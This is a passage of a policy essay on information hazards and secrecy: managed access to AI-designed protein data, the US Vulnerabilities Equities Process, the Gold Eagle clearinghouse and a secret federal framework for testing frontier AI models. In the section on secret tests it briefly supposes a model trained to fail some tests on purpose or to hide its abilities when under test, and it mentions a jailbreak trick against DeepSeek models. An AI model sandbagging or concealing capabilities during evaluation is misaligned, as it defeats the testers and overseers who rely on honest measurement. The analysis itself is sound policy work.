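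*Science* rejected the first version because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech. This didn't surprise Horvitz, who was trying to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. He recalled on the podcast that the peer reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details that the authors had withheld.

The reviewers had good reason to ask, because if nobody can repeat a study, readers must take its authors' word for it. This paper's authors included employees of Twist, IDT and several screening software developers, companies that stood to benefit from a published finding that their products now worked much better. Outsiders had similar difficulty checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but *Science* could refuse to publish this paper until it was satisfied.

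The authors proposed that an independent organisation hold the withheld material and give it to scientists with a legitimate use for it. *Science* accepted. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Some years earlier, another team had used AI to generate 40,000 molecules that met its criteria for resembling nerve agents, and had not published their structures. David Relman, a Stanford researcher, recalls that the team offered the result as a warning.

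Tiered access let the authors publish more than they otherwise would have. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, says the *Science* paper restored a lot of information that the preprint had left out. Even the preprint had more data than many papers on AI and biological risk, and she found that this made it more convincing to people working on responsible protein design.

### How IBBIS decides who sees the rest

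The organisation that holds the material is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit where Alexanian is technical lead. To decide what to withhold, the authors asked how much each piece would help someone who could already get the same AI tools free of charge. They sorted what remained into three tiers:

- the redesigned sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools had flagged
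- the computer code for repeating the study or building better screening systems

Alexanian was careful not to exaggerate the danger. She said that having the sequences might make life "a bit easier" for someone planning harm, who would no longer have to assemble the tools. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, withholding the data does little to stop an expert.

Anyone who wants access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian expects that most people with a reason to use the data will qualify. She says reviewers look for grounds to exclude someone instead of making each applicant prove exceptional merit, and that people without a recognisable institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives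 rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules allow the material to be released when the risk subsides, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Both provisions matter because a restriction can easily remain in place after the people who remember the reason for it are gone.

AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, which seems to overstate its independence. Microsoft led the study and pays for the scheme, and IBBIS employs one of the authors. A scientist who suspects the paper is wrong has to request the evidence from an organisation that helped write it, and sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing that evidence. IBBIS may well treat critics fairly, but a journal that copies the scheme could choose a gatekeeper that had no part in the research. The journal could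 also hear appeals itself.

Alexanian describes the arrangement as a pilot and hopes that people who fail to get access will say why. Biologists already accept similar checks. ImmPort, a source of immunology data, requires researchers to verify their identity, get approval for their intended use and sign an agreement before they download sensitive clinical or genetic data. Those rules protect the patients in the study, while IBBIS has the harder job of judging whether an applicant might hurt somebody else.

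### Whether screening is the right defence

Some critics think the repair was inadequate. Fudzilla quotes Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, who called the test weak and said that the repaired tools "fail a lot". He doubts that checking DNA orders can be an effective barrier at all. Adam Clore of IDT, a co-author of the paper, answered that DNA synthesis is still the most practical bottleneck. These positions are closer than they sound, since the most practical barrier may still let dangerous orders through, especially while some companies don't screen.

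Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological risks, wants protections built into the AI design tools, so that they apply before anyone orders DNA. Wittmann is sceptical of relying on the tools and would rather add defences elsewhere in the system. A person can see when an image generator has made a picture it shouldn't have, but a protein design doesn't show whether its maker wants a medicine or a weapon. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that attention to software flaws will distract people from secret government weapons programmes. A government with its own laboratories might not need to buy DNA.

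Diggans says Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and he thinks the number of people really trying to misuse DNA synthesis may be close to zero. The count can't include orders that the software missed, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. But if he is right, publishing sooner would also have been less risky.

Diggans would like to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools used in it were already two years old when the paper appeared. If each repeat took as long as the first study, it would come out about 18 months late. Alexanian wants AI developers to have a standard way, before publishing a discovery, to warn the people who must respond to it.

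### Screening and managed access in 2026

Policymakers still have to decide how many companies should screen DNA orders. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a guide for policymakers and funders, estimates that screening by roughly 80% of commercial providers would meaningfully reduce the risk. That reduction depends partly on secrecy, because an attacker who doesn't know which companies screen can't deliberately choose one that doesn't.

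Swire's point about repeated attempts helps explain why that might work, since each suspicious DNA order goes to a real company that may report the buyer. But the secrecy would be awkward to combine with the framework the US government drew up in 2024 to direct federal research money to DNA companies that screen. Scientists who must buy from those companies need to know which ones they are, and it's hard to see how attackers would not find out too. The government was rewriting the framework when Diggans described it in October 2025.

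Interest in tiered access has meanwhile spread from data to AI tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) proposes matching access to the level of risk. A tool that predicts how easily a new virus will spread can guide vaccine development, but might also help someone design a more harmful variant. NTI argues that managing access would also give overseers a basis for checking how people use the tools. Biohub, which provides biological AI models, already has a *Request for Research Access* form for researchers who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences. A review may take up to 30 days.

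A month's wait is reasonable for access to dangerous material but a considerable burden when the material is harmless. In March 2026 FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected on these grounds to a draft data policy from the US National Institutes of Health. The draft built on national security rules and did not distinguish data that identify a person from data with the identifying details removed. FABBS said that few of the agency's datasets pose a national security risk, and asked for tiers based on how much harm each kind of data could do. The *Science* paper had attempted such sorting for only one study, and it took more than a year.

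## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process: how the US government decides which software flaws to reveal

Anthropic and the Microsoft researchers wanted other people to repair the weaknesses they found, so they only had to decide whom to tell and when. An intelligence agency can instead keep a software flaw secret and use it to break into a foreign ministry's computers until somebody repairs it. But hospitals and banks at home often run the same software, so keeping the flaw secret leaves them exposed too.

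The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which software flaws to reveal. "Equities" is Washington jargon for different agencies' interests in a decision. The process covers zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. According to EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, announced in April 2014 that the process had a bias toward disclosure. In November 2017, the Trump administration published a charter explaining how it works.

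### How the board decides

An agency that discovers or buys a new flaw submits it to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the process's secretariat. The NSA forwards it to the other members of the Equities Review Board. The board includes the CIA, the budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. Gizmodo reports that members have five days to discuss whether to disclose the flaw. If they disagree, their technical experts look for a compromise, and the board can then decide by majority vote. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

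If the board decides to disclose a flaw, an agency should tell the software's maker within seven working days if possible. Each year, the board must reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

SiliconANGLE (2017) describes four criteria the board uses to decide whether to reveal a flaw. The first is how dangerous the flaw is, which depends on how many people use the product and whether they would install a patch. The second is what the government could do with the flaw. The third and fourth are the possible damage to American companies and to relations with other countries if it came out that the government had kept the flaw secret.

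By Pozen's reasoning about who shares a secret, the Commerce and State departments are valuable members because breaking into computers isn't their job. But the NSA, which runs the secretariat, has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret.

The charter also lets an agency leave a flaw out of the process if an agreement with a partner, such as a foreign intelligence service, restricts what the agency may do with it, or if the flaw is part of a sensitive operation. The agency reports these flaws directly to the board's chair. The details of these exceptions are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover a handful of flaws or most of the important ones.

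In *Grading the New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy*, Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the new policy a passing grade but saw room for improvement. Dave Aitel, who once worked for the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of its British counterpart GCHQ, had already called the process "broken" in IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*. Disclosing a flaw that an agency has already used can expose the earlier attack, because a target that keeps records of its network traffic can search them for signs of it.

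### What Congress and the public learn

When the charter came out, the White House coordinator Rob Joyce promised an annual report with figures to inform the public, according to TechTarget. Congress later passed a law, published by govinfo, requiring the Director of National Intelligence to give the intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they disclosed. An unclassified appendix must give the total disclosed and the number known to have been patched.

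The most recent public figures appear to cover the 2023 fiscal year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had first been considered by the board in earlier years, so the yearly review does seem to lead to some disclosures. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

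Senator Ron Wyden published the appendix after receiving it in the last days of the Biden administration. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review remain classified, so the 39 disclosed flaws could be 90% of about 43 or 10% of 390. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were or how long the agency used the rest before disclosing them.

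### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over another machine without a password and without its user doing anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines by itself. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In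 England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they cancelled 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

*White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (Dark Reading, 2017) connects the charter's publication that November to the Shadow Brokers leak. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also called on governments to consider the harm to civilians from hoarding flaws.

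The case shows that keeping a flaw secret also requires protecting the tools built on it, which even the NSA can fail to do. It also shows that the agency could get the flaw repaired fairly quickly once it wanted to, and the hospitals would have benefited if it had done so years earlier.

But the case doesn't show that disclosure alone would have stopped WannaCry. The patch had been available for 59 days when the attack began, and the affected hospitals were running Windows machines that were unpatched or too old to receive normal updates. If the flaw had been disclosed several years earlier, many of those machines would have been patched or retired before the attack, though probably not all of them. The case also doesn't show that the board made a bad decision, because the public doesn't know whether the board ever considered EternalBlue. Five years of intelligence may also have been worth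 a great deal, but the public can't judge that either.

WannaCry's makers got the flaw from a leak, not by finding it independently. An agency may also give away a secret flaw by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group called Buckeye, which researchers link to China, had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. One of the flaws the group used was closely related to the EternalBlue flaw. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

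### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Daniel's 2014 list of considerations also asked how likely it was that someone else would discover the flaw. Suppose that the chance of this is *p* each year. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance of rediscovery within *t* years is therefore

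1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

Two studies from 2017 give very different values for *p*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected since 2002, and estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of the zero-days in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library, and found that a second person or team independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

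| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance within five years | Average full years of secrecy, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 4.2 |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 56% | 3.2 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 67% | 2.7 |
| 50% (invented, for comparison) | 97% | 1.0 |

An agency that keeps a flaw secret for five years will probably still be the only one that knows about it if RAND's figure is right, but probably not if the Harvard team's figures are.

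The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND studied flaws that professionals had turned into working attack tools, and those professionals may have kept the ones that were hardest to find. In the Harvard study, Herr and his colleagues used reports on popular products that many people were searching for flaws, often for a reward. RAND also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed a Russian agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. The Harvard figures also miss finders who kept quiet, and they leave out some later rediscoveries because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it.

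RAND's collection is probably more like a government stockpile, but its 5.7% is better read as a minimum. That figure also applies to only one flaw. If an agency keeps ten flaws, each with an independent 5.7% chance of being found by outsiders within a year, there is a 44% chance that outsiders will find at least one in that time.

The formula leaves out theft, which was the problem with EternalBlue. If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals or leaks the flaw, the five-year risk at RAND's rate rises from 25% to 42%. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody outside the agencies knows the real figure.

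### What AI does to the calculation

Imagine a program with 1,000 hidden flaws, all equally hard to find. If outsiders find 57 of them a year, a flaw that the NSA is keeping secret has a 5.7% chance of being found that year. If AI lets outsiders find 300 a year, the flaw has a 30% chance of being found within a year and an 83% chance within five years. The agency could then expect much less use from each secret flaw, while everyone who runs the program would face a greater risk that a criminal had found it too.

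There is plenty of evidence that outsiders are finding more flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reports of AI-found flaws each covered one flaw or tens of them, and then Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model found more than 500. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's count of all publicly disclosed flaws, whoever found them, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

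It's harder to show that different searchers find the same flaws. The best example from 2026 is a pair of severe flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. According to *Examine Your Assumptions*, from the newsletter AI Central, the security firm Calif found them in August with an OpenAI model, and Wiz found them independently a few days later with a Google model. The flaws had gone unnoticed in the code for more than ten years, but if the newsletter is right, Calif could have kept them secret for less than a week.

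Other apparent overlaps are weaker evidence. The security company Aisle used smaller public models to replicate many of the findings Anthropic had published about Mythos, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes. But Aisle did this after publication, and it's much easier to find a flaw that somebody has already described. Another firm, Xint, claims to have reproduced Mythos findings in two open-source projects and to have found 12 more zero-days in the same code. This is the vendor's own account, given in Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026). If it's true, the 12 extra flaws suggest that overlap can be low, because one strong search left that many for the next to find. In the imaginary program, if there were 5,000 flaws instead of 1,000, finding 300 a year would mean each flaw had only a 6% chance of being found that year.

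However, an agency wants flaws that let it take over important machines remotely, and AI searches seem to turn up many of these. Google's analysts judged that half of the flaws probably found by AI allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. They think this is largely because researchers direct AI at infrastructure and other sensitive code. If so, *p* may be rising fastest for the flaws that agencies most want to keep.

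These cases are too few to establish a new value for *p*, but they make the 2017 estimates look out of date, and probably too low for heavily searched software. Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines partly for this reason.

AI also makes disclosure more dangerous, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups within seven. Attackers were known to have used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but the flaws an agency keeps secret are likely to be much more attractive to them than most. Disclosing such a flaw could hurt people who are slow to install the patch, but keeping it secret leaves everyone without a patch.

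Daniel himself now argues, in *After the Flood* (2026), that the coming surge of AI-found flaws demands changes to how the government retains them for attack. One obvious change would be monthly review. If others find 5.7% of retained flaws each year, waiting a year to reconsider is fairly safe, but at 50%, a flaw has an even chance of being found before the board reviews it again.

### Gold Eagle

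The government's main new arrangement in 2026 was a clearinghouse for getting software flaws repaired, which President Trump ordered on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and required the Treasury to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order also called for classified benchmarks for AI models. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July.

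Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle's software helps check the reports and remove duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that reports meeting CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE and go through the usual private disclosure to the maker there.

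*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists a wide range of intended recipients for information about unpatched flaws: software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure. At the launch, a senior official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that the clearinghouse was already accepting reports of flaws, but that administrators were still building a way to share them without leaks.

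Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them, though the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) promises speed and scale "never seen before". SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials had not specified who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law.

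Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the Treasury was the right agency to run the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for it and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, thought it could be valuable if it spared maintainers duplicate and false reports. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries", a concern that the Shadow Brokers leak supports.

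The executive order doesn't mention the VEP, so that process formally remains in place. The 2017 charter exempts flaws that outside researchers report for rapid disclosure, which should cover most of what arrives through VINCE. But the order also directs the clearinghouse to find flaws itself. A zero-day that government staff find with an AI model seems to be the kind of flaw that goes to the board under the charter, and the board could in principle decide to keep it secret.

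The published documents don't settle what happens in that case, or whether the NSA and the military may use a reported flaw while the software's maker is working on a repair. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, helps manage Gold Eagle. If a company suspects that its reports could help the military attack someone, it has a reason to send them elsewhere. The administration could remove much of that doubt with a public rule that every flaw entering the clearinghouse must be reported to the software's maker, and that no agency may use the flaw while the maker works on a repair.

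Gold Eagle could also help the VEP by publishing how often separate searchers report the same flaw, which it will be able to measure as it removes duplicates. That rate would give the board a current estimate of *p* without revealing any particular flaw. Agencies could also compare incoming reports with the flaws they are keeping secret and disclose any that match, though somebody would have to make the comparison without giving the NSA a list of everyone else's unpatched flaws.

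## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The executive order behind Gold Eagle also set up a way for the US government to test powerful AI models before their release. Officials finished the rules for this testing around 1 August 2026, briefed selected companies on them and declined to publish them. Keeping the rules secret also hides how officials make decisions, and it is less obvious how that information would help an attacker than how details of a software flaw would.

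### What the order classifies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to CBS News, he had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

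The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, AI developers can ask whether a model they are building counts as covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they give it to "trusted partners". Developers can work with officials to choose these partners, which receive the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

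David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he also confirmed that the review period was cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. He expected companies to complete the shorter review without delaying releases.

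Joining the framework is voluntary, but a company can't refuse the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that nobody can opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that a developer may never hear the result because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". In practice, though, the NSA would probably need a company's help to test an unreleased model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA may want to use the abilities it is judging, as it may with software flaws.

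The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, which leaves much of the system outside it.

| | Does the order classify it? | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Yes | Nothing |
| Threshold for a covered model | Apparently, as part of the benchmarking process | A loose definition from leaks |
| Framework for companies | No | The order's outline, and leaks |
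| Names of trusted partners | No | No official list |
| Results for a particular model | Not explicitly | Whatever the company or government chooses to reveal |

### A framework that few people have read

Companies and policy groups were already complaining about a lack of transparency in early July, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the government had no obligation to "broadcast" unclassified things to everyone, and didn't claim that the framework was classified.

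The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event later in the month to promote it.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Citing sources, an Axios *Scoop* (2026) on the August meetings reported that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had sent back changes to a draft, but that people briefed on the framework were essentially relying on memory. Even a company that had seen the rules might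 therefore struggle to check what it had agreed to.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Two days after news of the letter broke, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign of a publication date. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to reveal that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

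### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which may withhold them only under nine exemptions. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent four agencies requests about the framework and Gold Eagle. It asked about the participants, the legal authority and the rules around the classified benchmarks or thresholds, but not for the benchmarks or thresholds themselves. It asked the agencies to hurry because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the answers could soon be out of date. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September.

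The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, gives more detail from the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page:

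- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle
- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The official may have spoken loosely, or the document may contain classified thresholds. Officials may also have classified it later, which US rules allow even after somebody has requested a document, if a senior official takes responsibility. None of this explains why the government had to withhold all seven pages. The act requires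 an agency to release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government claims there is no such part. Yet the president has already published the framework's outline in his order, so releasing a paragraph that repeats it would give an attacker no new information.

The government gives a different reason for withholding the messages, saying that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. There is also a reasonable security argument, because hackers seeking access to an unreleased model could use a list of partners to choose which networks to break into. But the earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules.

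By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper citing Bloomberg, reported that members of the president's AI task force discussed the voluntary testing at a closed meeting that month. On 3 December officials met six companies about a separate safety accord, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The White House statement, as described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), set several deadlines for the accord but none for publishing the framework.

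### Secret tests and public rules

The government has said little in its own defence. The White House argues that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In August, Fortune (2026) couldn't establish whether the motive for the secrecy was national security, a wish to avoid outside experts' opinions or something else.

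There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A realistic hacking exercise may include a working method of attack, which criminals could copy. Developers who saw the exercises could also prepare for them. If the NSA used 100 exercises and designated any model that completed at least 60, a developer could train its model to fail 45 of them. The model would score at most 55 and avoid the designation while keeping nearly all its hacking ability.

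Carmakers have done something similar. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. In response, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests that it wouldn't describe in advance. It kept the emissions limits public because carmakers had to know what the law required.

The AI framework could work the same way. Officials could say that they test whether a model can break into a company's network without human help, but keep the particular networks secret. A developer could then lower its model's score honestly only by making the model worse at that whole kind of task. The developer could still try to make the model hide its abilities whenever it seemed to be under test, but it wouldn't need to see the framework to do that.

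Other parts of the government already disclose procedures while keeping sensitive material secret. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that NIST announced a programme in July to evaluate models using sequestered data, which it keeps from developers. The first Trump administration published the charter for deciding which software flaws to disclose, but continued to keep some flaws secret.

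The exact threshold is harder to publish safely. A developer that knew the threshold could stop just short of it, and readers might also infer which attacks the NSA thinks American networks can't withstand. Protect Democracy's decision not to ask for it seems sensible.

Early access also has intelligence value. A columnist for Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could help with attack and defence and is worth keeping private. The government could get flaws repaired before anyone else had the model, or use them for spying. This is a decent argument for delaying the release of a review's results, and sometimes for hiding that a particular model is under review. But it hardly justifies keeping the procedure secret, because any foreign government can already read in the published order that the US may get covered models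 early.

The columnist suspects there is not much to hide. In his view, researchers still don't understand large language models well enough for anyone to certify one as safe, so critics shouldn't assume that officials are concealing a working method. If he is right, publishing the framework might embarrass the government more than it would help attackers. It would also show outside researchers which parts needed work.

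Keeping rules secret also differs from keeping a flaw secret because officials aren't waiting for a repair, so they need to set a date for publishing the procedure or reconsidering the decision to withhold it. The White House has announced no date for either.

### Who loses when the rules are hidden

The critics disagree about how much regulation there should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stronger federal rules and argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears "de facto licensing" that is more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Without the text, neither can establish whether the framework is too weak, as the first group fears, or too strict, as Thierer fears.

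Secrecy may also keep the government from testing some of the models it wants to test. Suppose a small company that wasn't invited to the August meetings has a closed model that is unusually good at hacking. The company can't tell whether its model would qualify, what officials would ask for or how they would protect its trade secrets, so it might decide not to take part. Semafor says people in the industry worry about this possibility.

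OpenAI and Anthropic, on the other hand, could comment on the plans and prepare their next releases around them. Stan sees this as an advantage for the largest companies, since officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The advantage over open-source developers is probably smaller than this suggests, because the leaked definition covers only closed models and their open models wouldn't go through the review. They still have reason to care about the definition, since a future version of the framework might include them.

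The choice of trusted partners may matter more than the rules for developers. If two security firms compete for the same clients and only one gets a new model a month early, it can find and fix flaws that its rival can't. The rival can't learn whether it failed a reasonable test or had worse connections. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't properly oversee such a programme and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that this administration has a history of setting companies against each other for favourable treatment.

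That history isn't evidence that officials favoured anyone here. But an official who chose every partner fairly couldn't prove it to the firms she turned down. Publishing the criteria would help, although outsiders would still need someone to compare them with the actual choices. A congressional committee or an inspector general could do that privately, to keep the partners' names from hackers.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

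The order expressly says that Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models, and the government might reply that a voluntary scheme doesn't need published rules the way a law does. But the order also leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed it.

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the directive led to the suspension of public access worldwide. The bureau relied on an export power that no one had used before to control access to an AI model. It later let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without disclosing who they were or how agencies had chosen them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

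One explanation is that officials discovered a dangerous weakness in the models' safeguards. That would fit Fortune's report that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. If officials did find such a weakness, they may well have been right to act first and explain later, because attackers could have learned from an immediate explanation how to get past the safeguards.

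But Anthropic and the administration were also in conflict. TechRadar mentions an attempt by Trump to blacklist the company, and Allen says the administration has retaliated against AI companies for refusing to let their technology be used in certain ways. Retaliation could also explain why the models disappeared suddenly and came back after negotiations, so the events that outsiders could see are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

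Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI made a private agreement with the government in late June to limit its most advanced models to vetted partners. If true, this is some evidence against the idea that officials were singling out Anthropic, but OpenAI may still have got better terms, and outsiders can't compare the two arrangements.

The government could clear up much of this now that the models are available again. It could publish the general type of weakness, when officials learned of it and what Anthropic changed, without revealing the method of attack. If the same method still works against other companies' models, officials have a reason to wait, but they could say so and set a date for publication. They could also show the evidence to congressional committees in private. Customers who lost access with ninety minutes' notice would then have some basis for judging whether it might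 happen again.

### What the American and British institutes publish

The US government has published tests of AI models before. The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model. In the American part, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best comparison model.

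In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used public and private tests, and reported the scores without releasing the private questions. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation shows that a government body can publish useful results from secret tests. It is weaker evidence that CAISI is independent, because the administration had reason to welcome a report that made a Chinese competitor look bad.

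The centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre may simply lack the capacity to publish. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April a director was hired and fired within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent leader.

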